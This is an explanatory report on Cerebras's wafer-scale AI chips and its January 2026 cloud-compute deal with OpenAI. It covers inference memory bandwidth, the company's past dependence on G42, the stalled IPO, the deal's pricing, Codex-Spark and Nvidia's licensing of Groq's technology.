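# Cerebras as a challenger to Nvidia after its January 2026 deal with OpenAI

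## Cerebras before the OpenAI deal

Cerebras Systems is an American company that designs very large chips for artificial intelligence, builds computers around them and rents out the computers' processing power. Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, and four co-founders started it in the mid-2010s, and it is based in Sunnyvale, California. It competes with Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the world's AI work. In January 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras over three years. Early reports, among them SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026), put the price at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras (2026) put it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its share sale that May. OpenAI wanted faster performance at one stage of running a language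 model. Cerebras was a small company that, until shortly before the deal, got most of its revenue from a single customer in Abu Dhabi.

### How a language model produces an answer

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model stores what it learned in training as weights, billions of numbers that are read but not changed during inference.

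Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to every token of the prompt, so the speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In decode, the model writes the answer token by token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. It does only about two arithmetic operations per byte read, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). A GPU can do far more than two operations in the time a byte takes to arrive, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

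In a draft of its first share filing, Cerebras (2024) asserted that GPUs, which compete with its chips, can run at less than 5% of their capacity on interactive work. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), written at Google, which also designs AI chips, likewise describes decode as memory-bound and GPUs as inefficient at it. The paper also shows a growing imbalance between computing speed and memory speed. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they read memory, rose only 17-fold.

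Operators can partly remedy this by serving several users in the same step, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. The number of users served together, called the batch size, greatly affects cost. But the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Because every user has a separate cache, reading them stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Batching also doesn't speed up any one user's answer, because that requires faster memory.

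### A chip made from a whole wafer

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into separate chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece. Its manufacturer, TSMC, adds wiring across the lines where the cuts would normally go, creating a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres called the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE). A chip that large always contains flaws, so Cerebras builds in spare circuits, and the hardware shuts off the defective areas and routes around them.

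The third generation, the WSE-3, came out in March 2024. It has 900,000 cores, each with its own small store of SRAM, memory that is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) reports 48 KB per core, which adds up to the advertised 44 GB. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips beside the processor that are slower than SRAM but hold more, and every byte has to move from those stacks to the processor. The table compares the WSE-3 with the B200, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia was selling at the end of 2025.

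| | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm², in two pieces |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion |
| Memory on the chip itself (SRAM) | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB |
| Memory that holds the weights | SRAM | HBM |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 21 petabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |

These figures come from Cerebras's prospectus, but two of the B200 entries are calculated from ratios the company claims. Cerebras says its chip has 250 times the on-chip memory and 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, which implies 0.18 GB and 8 terabytes a second (TB/s) for the B200. The bandwidth figure is plausible. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks for a Blackwell GPU, and eight stacks running at the maximum speed for that type of memory would deliver about 10 TB/s.

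Some of the other multiples need qualification. Cerebras says its chip is 58 times larger than Nvidia's. That is true if the comparison is with one of the two pieces of silicon in a B200, but the Cerebras chip is 29 times larger than the two together. The bandwidth lead also shrinks as Nvidia's chips improve. In August 2024 Cerebras claimed 7,000 times the bandwidth of the leading GPU. By May 2026 the multiple had fallen to 2,625 for the same chip, the WSE-3. *Stencil Computations* uses the wrong unit for the rate at which the cores exchange data, giving 215 petabytes a second where the prospectus gives 214 petabits, about an eighth as much.

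### The speed ceiling for one user

During decode, a single user's answer can come no faster than the chip can read what each token requires:

speed (tokens per second) = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 70 GB of weights, for example 70 billion weights of one byte each, and suppose it uses all of them for every token. A B200 reads 8,000 GB a second, and 8,000 ÷ 70 gives a ceiling of about 114 tokens a second. The WSE-3 reads 21 million GB a second, which gives 300,000. (Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design and use only some of their weights for each token. For them the divisor is the part they read, so both ceilings rise.)

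Reported speeds are far below 300,000 tokens a second. Sacra's *Cerebras*, an investment research profile, lists 1,500 tokens a second for Qwen3-235B, an open model, and up to 950 for a coding model from the start-up Cognition. In its prospectus, Cerebras claims answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU services, far less than 2,625 times. Independent researchers got more out of the hardware, on smaller models. *WaferLLM* (2025) describes software written for the wafer that decoded 38 times as fast as vLLM, a standard program for serving models on GPUs, and used 1.7 times less energy per token.

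Part of the gap comes from the time data takes to cross the wafer. The figure of 21 petabytes a second counts all 900,000 cores reading at once. To use all of that bandwidth for one token, each layer of the model has to be spread across the entire wafer, and the cores then have to combine their partial results. The cores form a grid roughly 950 on a side, and each can pass messages only to its four immediate neighbours. At 300,000 tokens a second, each token takes 3.3 microseconds. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, has 80 layers that run one after another, so each layer would get about 42 nanoseconds. If a message takes one nanosecond per step (an assumption, for scale), it crosses 42 cores in that time, less than 5% of the grid's width.

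A 70 GB model also does not fit on one wafer, and moving data to the next one takes time. Sacra puts the best case for that transfer at two microseconds, even on the CS-4, the faster system Cerebras introduced in August 2026. That is well over half of the 3.3 microseconds available. The *WaferLLM* paper also cites shortcomings in Cerebras's software and hardware, and model designs that do not suit the wafer.

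Using several GPUs at once narrows the gap further. Eight B200s can each hold an eighth of the model and read their shares simultaneously, which raises the ceiling for the 70 GB model from 114 to about 914 tokens a second. But the GPUs must synchronise at every layer, over links that *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) describes as inherently slower to respond than wiring on a wafer. Past some point, adding another GPU makes the answer slower. Cerebras's speed advantage for a single user was therefore closer to tenfold than a thousandfold.

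### Little memory, high prices, less software

The SRAM that makes the wafer fast also limits how much it can hold. A B200 can fit a 70 GB model in its HBM and still have space left, while Cerebras needs at least two wafers, and some of their memory has to go to users' caches. In a post about serving one of OpenAI's models, Cerebras (2026) explained how it splits a model that is too large for one wafer. It gives each wafer a consecutive run of layers and sends only the intermediate result from one wafer to the next, so little data has to move between them. But each token has to pass through the wafers one after another, so adding wafers increases capacity without raising the maximum speed for a single user. A model with 180 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 360 GB and needs nine wafers for its weights alone, and a model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 23.

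The alternative is to keep the weights in ordinary memory outside the wafer and stream them in. Cerebras designed such a system for training, where it works well because each weight that arrives is used for many tokens, but it is far too slow for answering a single user. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool, estimates that the 360 GB model would take 21.5 milliseconds a token on five of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs and 300 milliseconds, 14 times as long, on one WSE-3 with streamed weights. Cerebras has not published how fast the wafer can take in data, so the calculation assumes 1.2 TB/s. That looks generous, because the system connects to the outside through 100-gigabit Ethernet links and would need 96 of them to carry that much.

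Ma and Patterson conclude that chips relying on SRAM alone are "insufficient". They say Cerebras and Groq, another start-up that relied on SRAM, made a reasonable bet a decade ago, but language models outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory. This is hard to dispute as an account of capacity, but it omits the alternative of buying more wafers, which is expensive.

Cerebras does not publish a price list. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* put the first generation at "$2 million+" but gave no figure for the second. Cerebras (2024) announced that the third generation cost the same as the second. Sacra puts current systems in the millions of dollars each. At $2 million apiece, the nine wafers for the 360 GB model would cost $18 million. Whether that is expensive depends on how many users those wafers can serve at once, and there is no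 good public evidence on this for 2025.

Cerebras's other handicap was software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and *Quick S-1 Teardown*, an investor's reading of the 2024 share filing, counts the resulting lock-in as a large part of Nvidia's value. Cerebras's compiler takes models written in PyTorch, the usual framework, and fits them to the wafer without CUDA. That is enough for customers who pay to use a model by the token, because they never deal with the chip. But the tools for programming the hardware directly were immature. *WaferLLM* presents a routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector, the basic operation of decode, that ran four to eight times faster than Cerebras's own optimised version. Many more people have looked for such inefficiencies in Nvidia's libraries.

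### One customer in Abu Dhabi

For most of its first decade, Cerebras sold computers, mainly for training. The founders recall in the prospectus that the systems they delivered in 2020 and 2022 appealed to a few buyers in supercomputing and the life sciences but otherwise "struggled to find a home". In 2022 the company had revenue of $24.6 million and a net loss of $177.7 million. When the WSE-3 chip went on sale, Cerebras still described it as "purpose built for training". The company did not open its inference cloud, where developers pay for a hosted model to answer their prompts, until the summer of 2024.

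Cerebras had two lines of business. Customers who wanted control over their data bought whole systems and installed them on their own sites. Others rented computing time, either in Cerebras's cloud or in Condor Galaxy, a cloud made of Cerebras machines. Hardware brought in $104.3 million, about three quarters, of the company's $136.4 million in revenue for the first half of 2024.

G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, owned Condor Galaxy and accounted for nearly all of Cerebras's hardware business. It supplied 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. All other customers together spent about $18 million with Cerebras in those six months. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* noted how little revenue had come from government agencies and from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft,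 whose purchases made Nvidia rich.

In May 2024 G42 committed to buying $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024). Cerebras's revenue from all customers was $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025, which together is little more than half of that commitment. Revenue can be recorded long after orders and payments, so these totals don't show whether G42 bought less than it had committed to or bought it later.

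### The share sale that did not happen

Cerebras disclosed its plans for an initial public offering (IPO) in September 2024. G42, a Cerebras customer, had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares, which would give it a stake of more than 5%. That prompted a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body under the Treasury that checks foreign stakes in American companies for national security risks. US officials were worried about G42's links to China. G42 had once had close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, but cut them in 2024 to win approval for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

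The two companies first notified the committee of the purchase themselves. They then changed the deal to non-voting shares, argued that this put it outside the committee's jurisdiction, and asked to withdraw the notice. The review continued, and in October 2024 Wang, Cherney and Hu reported for Reuters that Cerebras would probably call off the investor meetings planned for the following week. Five months later, Cerebras was still waiting. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025), also a Reuters story, attributed the later delay to the change of administration, because the Treasury post that oversees these reviews was vacant and career officials were wary of approving a company with G42's history on their own.

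Within the week, on 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had settled "all open issues" with CFIUS, Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported. This removed the legal obstacle, but Cerebras still depended on G42. NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* noted that the company still had no date for trading to start.

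Cerebras instead raised $1.1 billion privately in September 2025, in a round led by the fund managers Fidelity and Atreides that valued it at $8.1 billion, including the new money. Feldman said the round would not change the plan to go public. Days later, on 3 October, the company asked to withdraw its IPO filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Cerebras gave no reason in the request except that it did not intend to go ahead with that offering "at this time". SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) could not establish whether the withdrawal was related to the funding.

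Cerebras's valuation in its September 2025 funding round was roughly the same as it had been sixteen months earlier, despite fast growth, a cleared security review and a boom in AI shares. Reuters put the valuation at about $8 billion after G42's commitment in May 2024. In March 2025, one of its sources claimed that the figure had since nearly doubled, but the September round does not support that claim.

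### New customers, and Nvidia at the end of 2025

By then, Cerebras's list of customers had changed. Its announcement of the September round said that AWS (Amazon's cloud division), Meta, IBM, the French model developer Mistral, Cognition and the note-taking company Notion were among those that had chosen it that year, and that it was serving trillions of tokens a month (Cerebras, 2025). Most of these customers were buying inference, and they chose Cerebras for its speed. Meta picked it to power a service that gives developers access to its Llama models, with answers up to 18 times faster than on GPUs, according to Sacra. Notion used Cerebras for a search feature that responds in under 300 milliseconds.

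Cerebras named these customers but did not say how much they paid, so the list is weak evidence of revenue. A company can use Cerebras for one feature and run everything else on Nvidia, as Meta did. Still, these customers showed some demand for fast decode from companies with no ties to the Gulf, and serving them gave Cerebras practice in running a public service, which it had barely attempted before the summer of 2024.

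None of this had hurt Nvidia's position. Its share of the AI chip market is usually given as about 85%, but Sacra reports that figure without a date or source, so it is only a rough guide. Cerebras's share is easier to estimate. Its prospectus cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of $251 billion for the 2025 market in training infrastructure and the part of inference open to Cerebras. Cerebras's revenue of $510 million was 0.2% of that.

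## January 2026: the deal is announced and first read

Cerebras and OpenAI announced their agreement on 14 January 2026. The price reported that day was more than $10 billion, about seven times G42's 2024 commitment. The two companies confirmed the amount of computing power, the timetable and the purpose, but the price came from unnamed sources.

### What the companies announced

OpenAI (2026) said it was adding 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency" computing, which responds with very little delay. The capacity would arrive in stages through 2028, and OpenAI would gradually use it for more kinds of work. OpenAI said that people who get answers at once use AI more and bring it "higher-value workloads". Sachin Katti, who works on OpenAI's infrastructure, described a portfolio that "matches the right systems to the right workloads". The statement did not suggest that Cerebras would replace another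 supplier.

Cerebras (2026) added that deliveries would begin in 2026 and called the project the largest high-speed inference deployment in the world. It repeated its claim that its systems produce answers up to 15 times faster than GPUs, and noted that such comparisons come from outside benchmarks or its own tests and vary with the model and workload. Feldman compared the change to the arrival of broadband.

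Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that Cerebras would also host the equipment. According to a Reuters story carried in ThePrint, *OpenAI to buy 750 MW of computing power from chipmaker Cerebras* (2026), Cerebras builds or leases data centres and fills them with its own machines, and OpenAI pays to run its models there as a cloud service. OpenAI was therefore renting computing power, although some later reports described the deal as a purchase of chips. The difference is large for Cerebras because a company that sells a machine can record the revenue on delivery, while one that rents it out has to find the building, make the machine and then earn the money back over years.

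Feldman told Reuters that talks began in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, ran at 3,000 tokens a second on Cerebras's cloud, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026). Feldman told CNBC that engineers from the two companies worked together on these models, which led to a preliminary agreement just before Thanksgiving. The master contract followed in December, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. So Cerebras was already talking to OpenAI when it raised money at an $8.1 billion valuation in September and withdrew its filing to go public in October.

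The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* reports that OpenAI and Cerebras had already considered a partnership in 2017, as shown in court documents from Elon Musk's legal fight with Sam Altman. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and was an early investor in Cerebras.

### What $10 billion for 750 megawatts means

Neither company disclosed the price. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that it was more than $10 billion, citing "people familiar with the matter" in a passage that OODA Loop's *OpenAI Forges Multibillion-Dollar Computing Partnership With Cerebras* reproduces. Bloomberg also cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters cited a single source. The three reports agree, but the same people may have spoken to all three news organisations, which would make the agreement weaker confirmation of the price.

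A megawatt measures how much electricity equipment can draw at one moment, not how much computing it can do. AI companies use it to size their orders because electricity and cooling often limit what a data centre can hold, and because the unit works for any kind of chip. Ordering in megawatts also lets the supplier install newer machines during a multi-year contract. Reuters equates 30 gigawatts (30,000 megawatts) with the consumption of roughly 25 million American homes, and by that ratio 750 megawatts would supply about 625,000.

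One WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, according to Xie and colleagues, so the deal's 750 megawatts would run at most 30,000 of them. The real number is lower if the 750 megawatts includes cooling and supporting equipment, which neither announcement makes clear.

The implied price is simple to work out:

$10 billion ÷ 750 megawatts = about $13.3 million per megawatt

That price covers the whole term. Xie and colleagues report that each tranche runs for three to four years, so the annual price is $3.3 million to $4.4 million per megawatt.

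Altman had said that OpenAI's wider plans committed it to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts, or about $47 million per megawatt. That figure is for developing capacity, while the Cerebras figure is for renting it for a few years, so the difference between them does not show that Cerebras is cheaper. A price per megawatt also leaves out how many tokens each megawatt produces and how fast, and the cost of serving a user depends on both.

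The price can, however, be checked against the cost of making the machines. Xie and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that the parts for one Cerebras system and its supporting server cost about $450,000. Parts for 30,000 systems would therefore cost $13.5 billion, more than the reported value of the deal. Even 20,000 systems would need $9 billion in parts, leaving very little for assembly, data centres and profit. Unless Cerebras had agreed to terrible terms, the true price had to be well above $10 billion. It was about twice that, according to Gardizy and Pau's later report, *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*, and Cerebras's own prospectus.

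### A small part of OpenAI's plans

OpenAI already had much larger agreements with three other chip companies. In September 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement with Nvidia for up to 10 gigawatts of chips. The Decoder noted that the two companies had still not finalized it when the Cerebras deal was announced. In October 2025 OpenAI also announced agreements with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, for 6 gigawatts and with the chip designer Broadcom for 10 gigawatts.

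| Supplier | What it would supply | Size | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | up to 10 GW | preliminary agreement |
| Broadcom | a custom chip developed with OpenAI | 10 GW | chip in development |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | 6 GW | signed, chip not yet available |
| Cerebras | inference as a cloud service | 0.75 GW | signed, first capacity due in 2026 |

Cerebras accounts for 2.8% of the total in the table and 2.5% of the 30 gigawatts that Altman had mentioned. Both are shares of planned power capacity, much of which did not exist yet. The totals also include both training and inference, but the Cerebras capacity is all for inference, so its share of OpenAI's inference capacity would be higher.

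Spread evenly over three years, the $10 billion deal would bring Cerebras about $3.3 billion a year, more than six times its 2025 revenue.

### Did the order prove the technology?

insideHPC suggested that this might be the "break-out moment" that would take Cerebras's processor from a niche into the mainstream. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *Cerebras Inks Transformative $10 Billion Inference Deal With OpenAI*, was interested in cost. He argued that the price of inference would have to fall faster than it had so far if generative AI was to go mainstream.

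The order was some evidence in favor of the hardware, because OpenAI knows as much about running language models as any company, and its engineers had worked with Cerebras's machines before signing. But the model they had worked on, gpt-oss-120B, is small enough to fit on a few wafers. As of January, OpenAI had not publicly run any of its own commercial models on Cerebras hardware, and Cerebras had never operated anything close to 750 megawatts. The contract showed that OpenAI expected the technology to work at scale, which is weaker evidence than a working service.

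According to SiliconANGLE, Feldman told CNBC that Cerebras had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs, with data centres in the United States and abroad and more on the way. That is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' later estimate that Cerebras would have to ship about ten times as many servers by 2028 as it had in its whole history.

SemiAnalysis had been sceptical of chips that rely on SRAM. Xie and colleagues trace the firm's change of mind to December 2025, when Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, the other start-up that had bet on such chips, and about 90% of Groq's staff were to move to Nvidia. If the market leader would pay that much for fast inference, the speed of Cerebras's wafer was probably valuable too. Customers' willingness to pay extra for faster answers then strengthened the case. The Groq deal did more than OpenAI's order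 to make Cerebras's approach credible to these analysts.

### From one large customer to another

Several outlets presented the deal as a way out of Cerebras's dependence on G42. SiliconANGLE said it would let the company diversify its revenue, and Reuters called it key to the share sale Cerebras was preparing to attempt again in the second quarter of 2026. TechInformed said more generally that large multiyear contracts can help with the risk of relying on one customer.

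The deal made Cerebras less dependent on G42, but it would leave the company as exposed to one customer's decisions as before unless its other business grew several times over. If OpenAI paid $3.3 billion a year and all other customers together kept paying the $510 million they paid in 2025, OpenAI would supply 87% of revenue, the same share as G42 in the first half of 2024. Unlike G42, OpenAI was American, which removed the kind of security concern that had held up the first share sale, and it was buying for a product with more than 900 million weekly users.

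### Why OpenAI wanted another supplier

The Decoder read the agreement as part of OpenAI's search for cheaper alternatives to Nvidia, and as a sign of growing competition in inference. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, thought scarcity mattered more. In *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras to Secure AI Computing Power*, he described a shift from buying GPUs opportunistically to "long-term capacity locking". Katti's remarks to the Journal support this view. "The biggest predictor of OpenAI revenue is how much compute is there," he said, adding that compute and revenue had both tripled in each of the past two years.

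Speed explains OpenAI's choice of Cerebras better than a shortage of computing power does. OpenAI was certainly short of computing power, but the deal supplies only 2.5% of its planned total, which does little to relieve a shortage. OpenAI cited speed in its announcement, and Katti told the Journal that the company was particularly interested in using the chips for coding, where a programmer may wait for a long answer many times a day.

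Nearly three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) cited eight sources who said OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and had been looking for alternatives since 2025. The Decoder's summary of the findings, *OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Nvidia chips sparked Cerebras deal*, says the complaint was about inference speed and that OpenAI wanted other hardware for about 10% of its future inference needs. Groq had been another candidate until its licensing deal with Nvidia ruled it out.

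Altman responded the same day, writing on X that Nvidia makes "the best AI chips in the world" and that OpenAI hoped to be "a gigantic customer for a very long time" (Gallagher, 2026, *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*). He had reasons to be polite, since Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI had been stalled for months. But his statement and the Reuters report can both be true, because OpenAI could consider Nvidia's chips the best overall and still find them too slow for a tenth of its work.

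There is less evidence on cost. A person with knowledge of the meeting told The Information that OpenAI executives spent extra time on the Cerebras deal at a later presentation to investors. Its reporters thought this might in one way be OpenAI's most important chip deal, because it reflected a strategy of lowering costs by using different hardware for different jobs. That is plausible, but neither company had published what a token would cost OpenAI on Cerebras or on Nvidia. Faster answers could also justify a higher cost per token if users were willing to pay more for them.

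### Could OpenAI pay?

SiliconANGLE reported that some analysts doubted OpenAI could pay for everything it had ordered. The company had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and had signed nearly $600 billion of cloud contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Reuters mentioned wider fears of a bubble like the dotcom boom. Altman responded that the contracts were phased and that future revenue would cover them.

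The Cerebras contract adds less than 2% to that $600 billion, so it is very unlikely to determine whether OpenAI stays solvent. But its annual cost of $3.3 billion is about a quarter of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If revenue tripled again, to around $39 billion, OpenAI could manage the payments to Cerebras, but it would still need a way to meet its other commitments. SiliconANGLE expected investors to cover the bill for the foreseeable future, and noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $10 billion from Amazon.

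Cerebras had more to lose than Nvidia if OpenAI cut back. Nvidia could sell its GPUs to other buyers, but Cerebras would have leased buildings and made thousands of specialised machines mainly for one customer. Outsiders could not judge that risk properly in January, because they did not yet know that OpenAI had also agreed to lend Cerebras money and would receive warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price.

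### Investors nearly triple the valuation

Private investors were willing to take the risk. On 3 February Cerebras (2026) announced a $1 billion funding round, led by the investment firm Tiger Global, that valued it at about $23 billion including the new money. Fidelity and Atreides, which led the September round, took part again, as did AMD, which competes with Cerebras and was about to supply OpenAI. The round came only four months after the previous one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras raises $1B more for its wafer-size AI chip* (2026).

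The press had reported the fundraising talks, at a valuation of $22 billion, on 13 January, the day before the OpenAI announcement. The price may still have reflected the deal, because the preliminary agreement was almost two months old by then and investors putting in this much money would normally expect to see a company's largest contract. Excluding the new $1 billion, Cerebras's valuation had risen by about $14 billion since September, more than the $10 billion of revenue that the press had attributed to the contract. The valuation was now 45 times the company's 2025 revenue.

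## February and March 2026: the first OpenAI model on Cerebras and Nvidia's own fast-inference chips

On 12 February 2026, four weeks after announcing the deal, OpenAI released its first commercial model to run on Cerebras hardware. A month later, Nvidia announced its own machine for fast decode that uses technology it licensed from Groq in December 2025.

### Codex-Spark

By early 2026, the main models in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could work on a task alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Spark, a model for programmers who want to ask for a small change, see it almost at once and interrupt if it is wrong. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI did not say how much smaller. It runs on Cerebras's WSE-3 chip and produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. By default, it makes minimal edits and runs tests only when asked.

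OpenAI released Spark as a research preview to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid plans. A few companies also got access through the API, which lets outside software call the model. Spark handled only text, up to 128,000 tokens at a time. OpenAI warned that users might have to queue when demand was high, and said it was still working with Cerebras to add data centre capacity and prepare its larger models for the hardware.

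Spark, the smaller model, was clearly worse at hard tasks. The Decoder reported that it scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out software work, while the full GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. OpenAI emphasised that Spark finished in a fraction of the time. That speed is worth the lower accuracy for a programmer who checks each edit, but not for unsupervised work.

### Where the speed came from

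OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from the chip. The model was smaller, the hardware was different, and OpenAI had rewritten parts of its software, because delays elsewhere become noticeable once a model writes this fast. The new software kept one connection open between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers, and streamlined how sessions start and how responses are sent back. OpenAI reported that these changes cut the overhead of each exchange with the server by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the wait for the first token by 50%. None of the changes depends on Cerebras, and OpenAI planned to extend them to all its models.

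At about 60 tokens a second, which Nvidia says is the speed of today's most popular coding agents, a 500-token edit takes about 8.3 seconds to write. At 1,000 tokens a second it takes half a second. Assuming the first token used to appear after one second, the software changes save another half second, and the total wait falls from 9.3 seconds to 1 second. The software accounts for only about 6% of that saving, but it cuts the wait that remains after the faster generation by a third, from 1.5 seconds to 1 second.

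The other 94% comes from the chip and the smaller model together. A smaller model also runs faster on GPUs, and OpenAI did not say how fast Spark runs on one, so the two effects can't be separated. Some of the wait, such as the time an agent's tests take to run, depends on neither the chip nor the model.

### What a small model in preview could prove

Spark resolved one of the doubts left over from January, because OpenAI had connected Cerebras's machines to the same production system that serves its other models, and paying customers were using them. That is better evidence than a contract or a demonstration with an open model on Cerebras's own cloud.

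Spark was weaker evidence about large models. A trillion-weight model needs 23 wafers, but passing each token through all of them would not necessarily slow the model much, since at 1,000 tokens a second each token has a millisecond and a transfer between wafers can take microseconds. Cost was the bigger unknown, because 23 wafers have to serve many users at once to pay for themselves, and neither company said how many users shared the machines that ran Spark. Cerebras did later run GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, at up to 750 tokens a second, as *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) announced in August.

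The preview also gave little evidence of demand, because use of Spark did not count towards subscribers' normal limits and they could try it without giving anything up. The economics of the Cerebras deal depended on subscribers paying more for speed, and it was still unclear whether they would.

### OpenAI still relied on Nvidia

In its announcement of Spark, OpenAI wrote that GPUs "remain foundational" to both training and inference and "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage", while Cerebras was for work that needs very fast responses. The post did not name Nvidia. Ten days earlier, in response to the Reuters report that OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of Nvidia's chips, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that Nvidia powered the vast majority of the company's inference and gave the best performance per dollar.

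Seven of Reuters' eight sources said Nvidia's hardware produced answers too slowly for certain jobs, such as writing software and exchanging data with other programs. Only one source said 10% of OpenAI's inference would need other hardware, and only one source said staff blamed Nvidia's GPUs for some of Codex's weaknesses.

Altman had himself confirmed the main point on 30 January, when he told reporters that people using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work". He named the Cerebras deal as one way to provide it, and added that speed mattered less to casual users of ChatGPT. Three days later, he praised Nvidia's chips on X and wondered "where all this insanity is coming from". OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which relied more on Google's own chips. Reuters said those chips can outperform general-purpose GPUs at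 inference.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, four times the size of its earlier Cerebras order, and another 2 gigawatts for training. Nvidia also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, less than a third of the $100 billion it had proposed in September.

### Nvidia licenses Groq's technology

Nvidia had started to address the speed problem before any of this became public. According to Reuters, it approached several companies that make SRAM-based chips, including Cerebras and Groq, about a possible acquisition. Cerebras declined and signed with OpenAI.

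Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that it had agreed to license its inference technology to Nvidia. It described the licence as non-exclusive, which means that Groq can license the same designs to others. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, and Sunny Madra, its president, would move to Nvidia with other members of the team. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive and keep running its cloud service.

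The statement gives no price. Axios' *Nvidia deal a big win for Groq employees and investors* (2025) cites sources close to the deal who valued it at around $20 billion and said no shares changed hands. Reuters' sources called it an all-cash deal and said investors had been considering a valuation of about $14 billion for Groq. Nvidia therefore paid about 40% more than that valuation of the whole company for a team of engineers and a licence it might have to share. It presumably placed a high value on the engineers, or on the time it would save by not designing such a chip itself.

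Axios expected Groq's shareholders to receive large payouts. But in October 2026, former Groq engineers sued the board, alleging that it had handed Nvidia both the chip and the team that built it and had kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

### Many small chips instead of one wafer

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). Like the WSE, it keeps the model's weights in SRAM. But an LPU is an ordinary-sized chip with only 500 megabytes of SRAM, so a language model has to run across many of them. Nvidia's first version, the Groq 3 LPU, comes in a rack of 256 called the Groq 3 LPX. The table lists Nvidia's figures for the chip and the rack alongside those for the WSE-3.

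| | Cerebras WSE-3 | One Groq 3 LPU | LPX rack of 256 LPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 0.5 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 21 petabytes a second | 0.15 petabytes a second | about 38 petabytes a second |
| Time to read all of it once | 2.1 microseconds | 3.3 microseconds | 3.3 microseconds |

(Nvidia rounds the rack's bandwidth up to 40 petabytes a second. The last row is the first divided by the second.)

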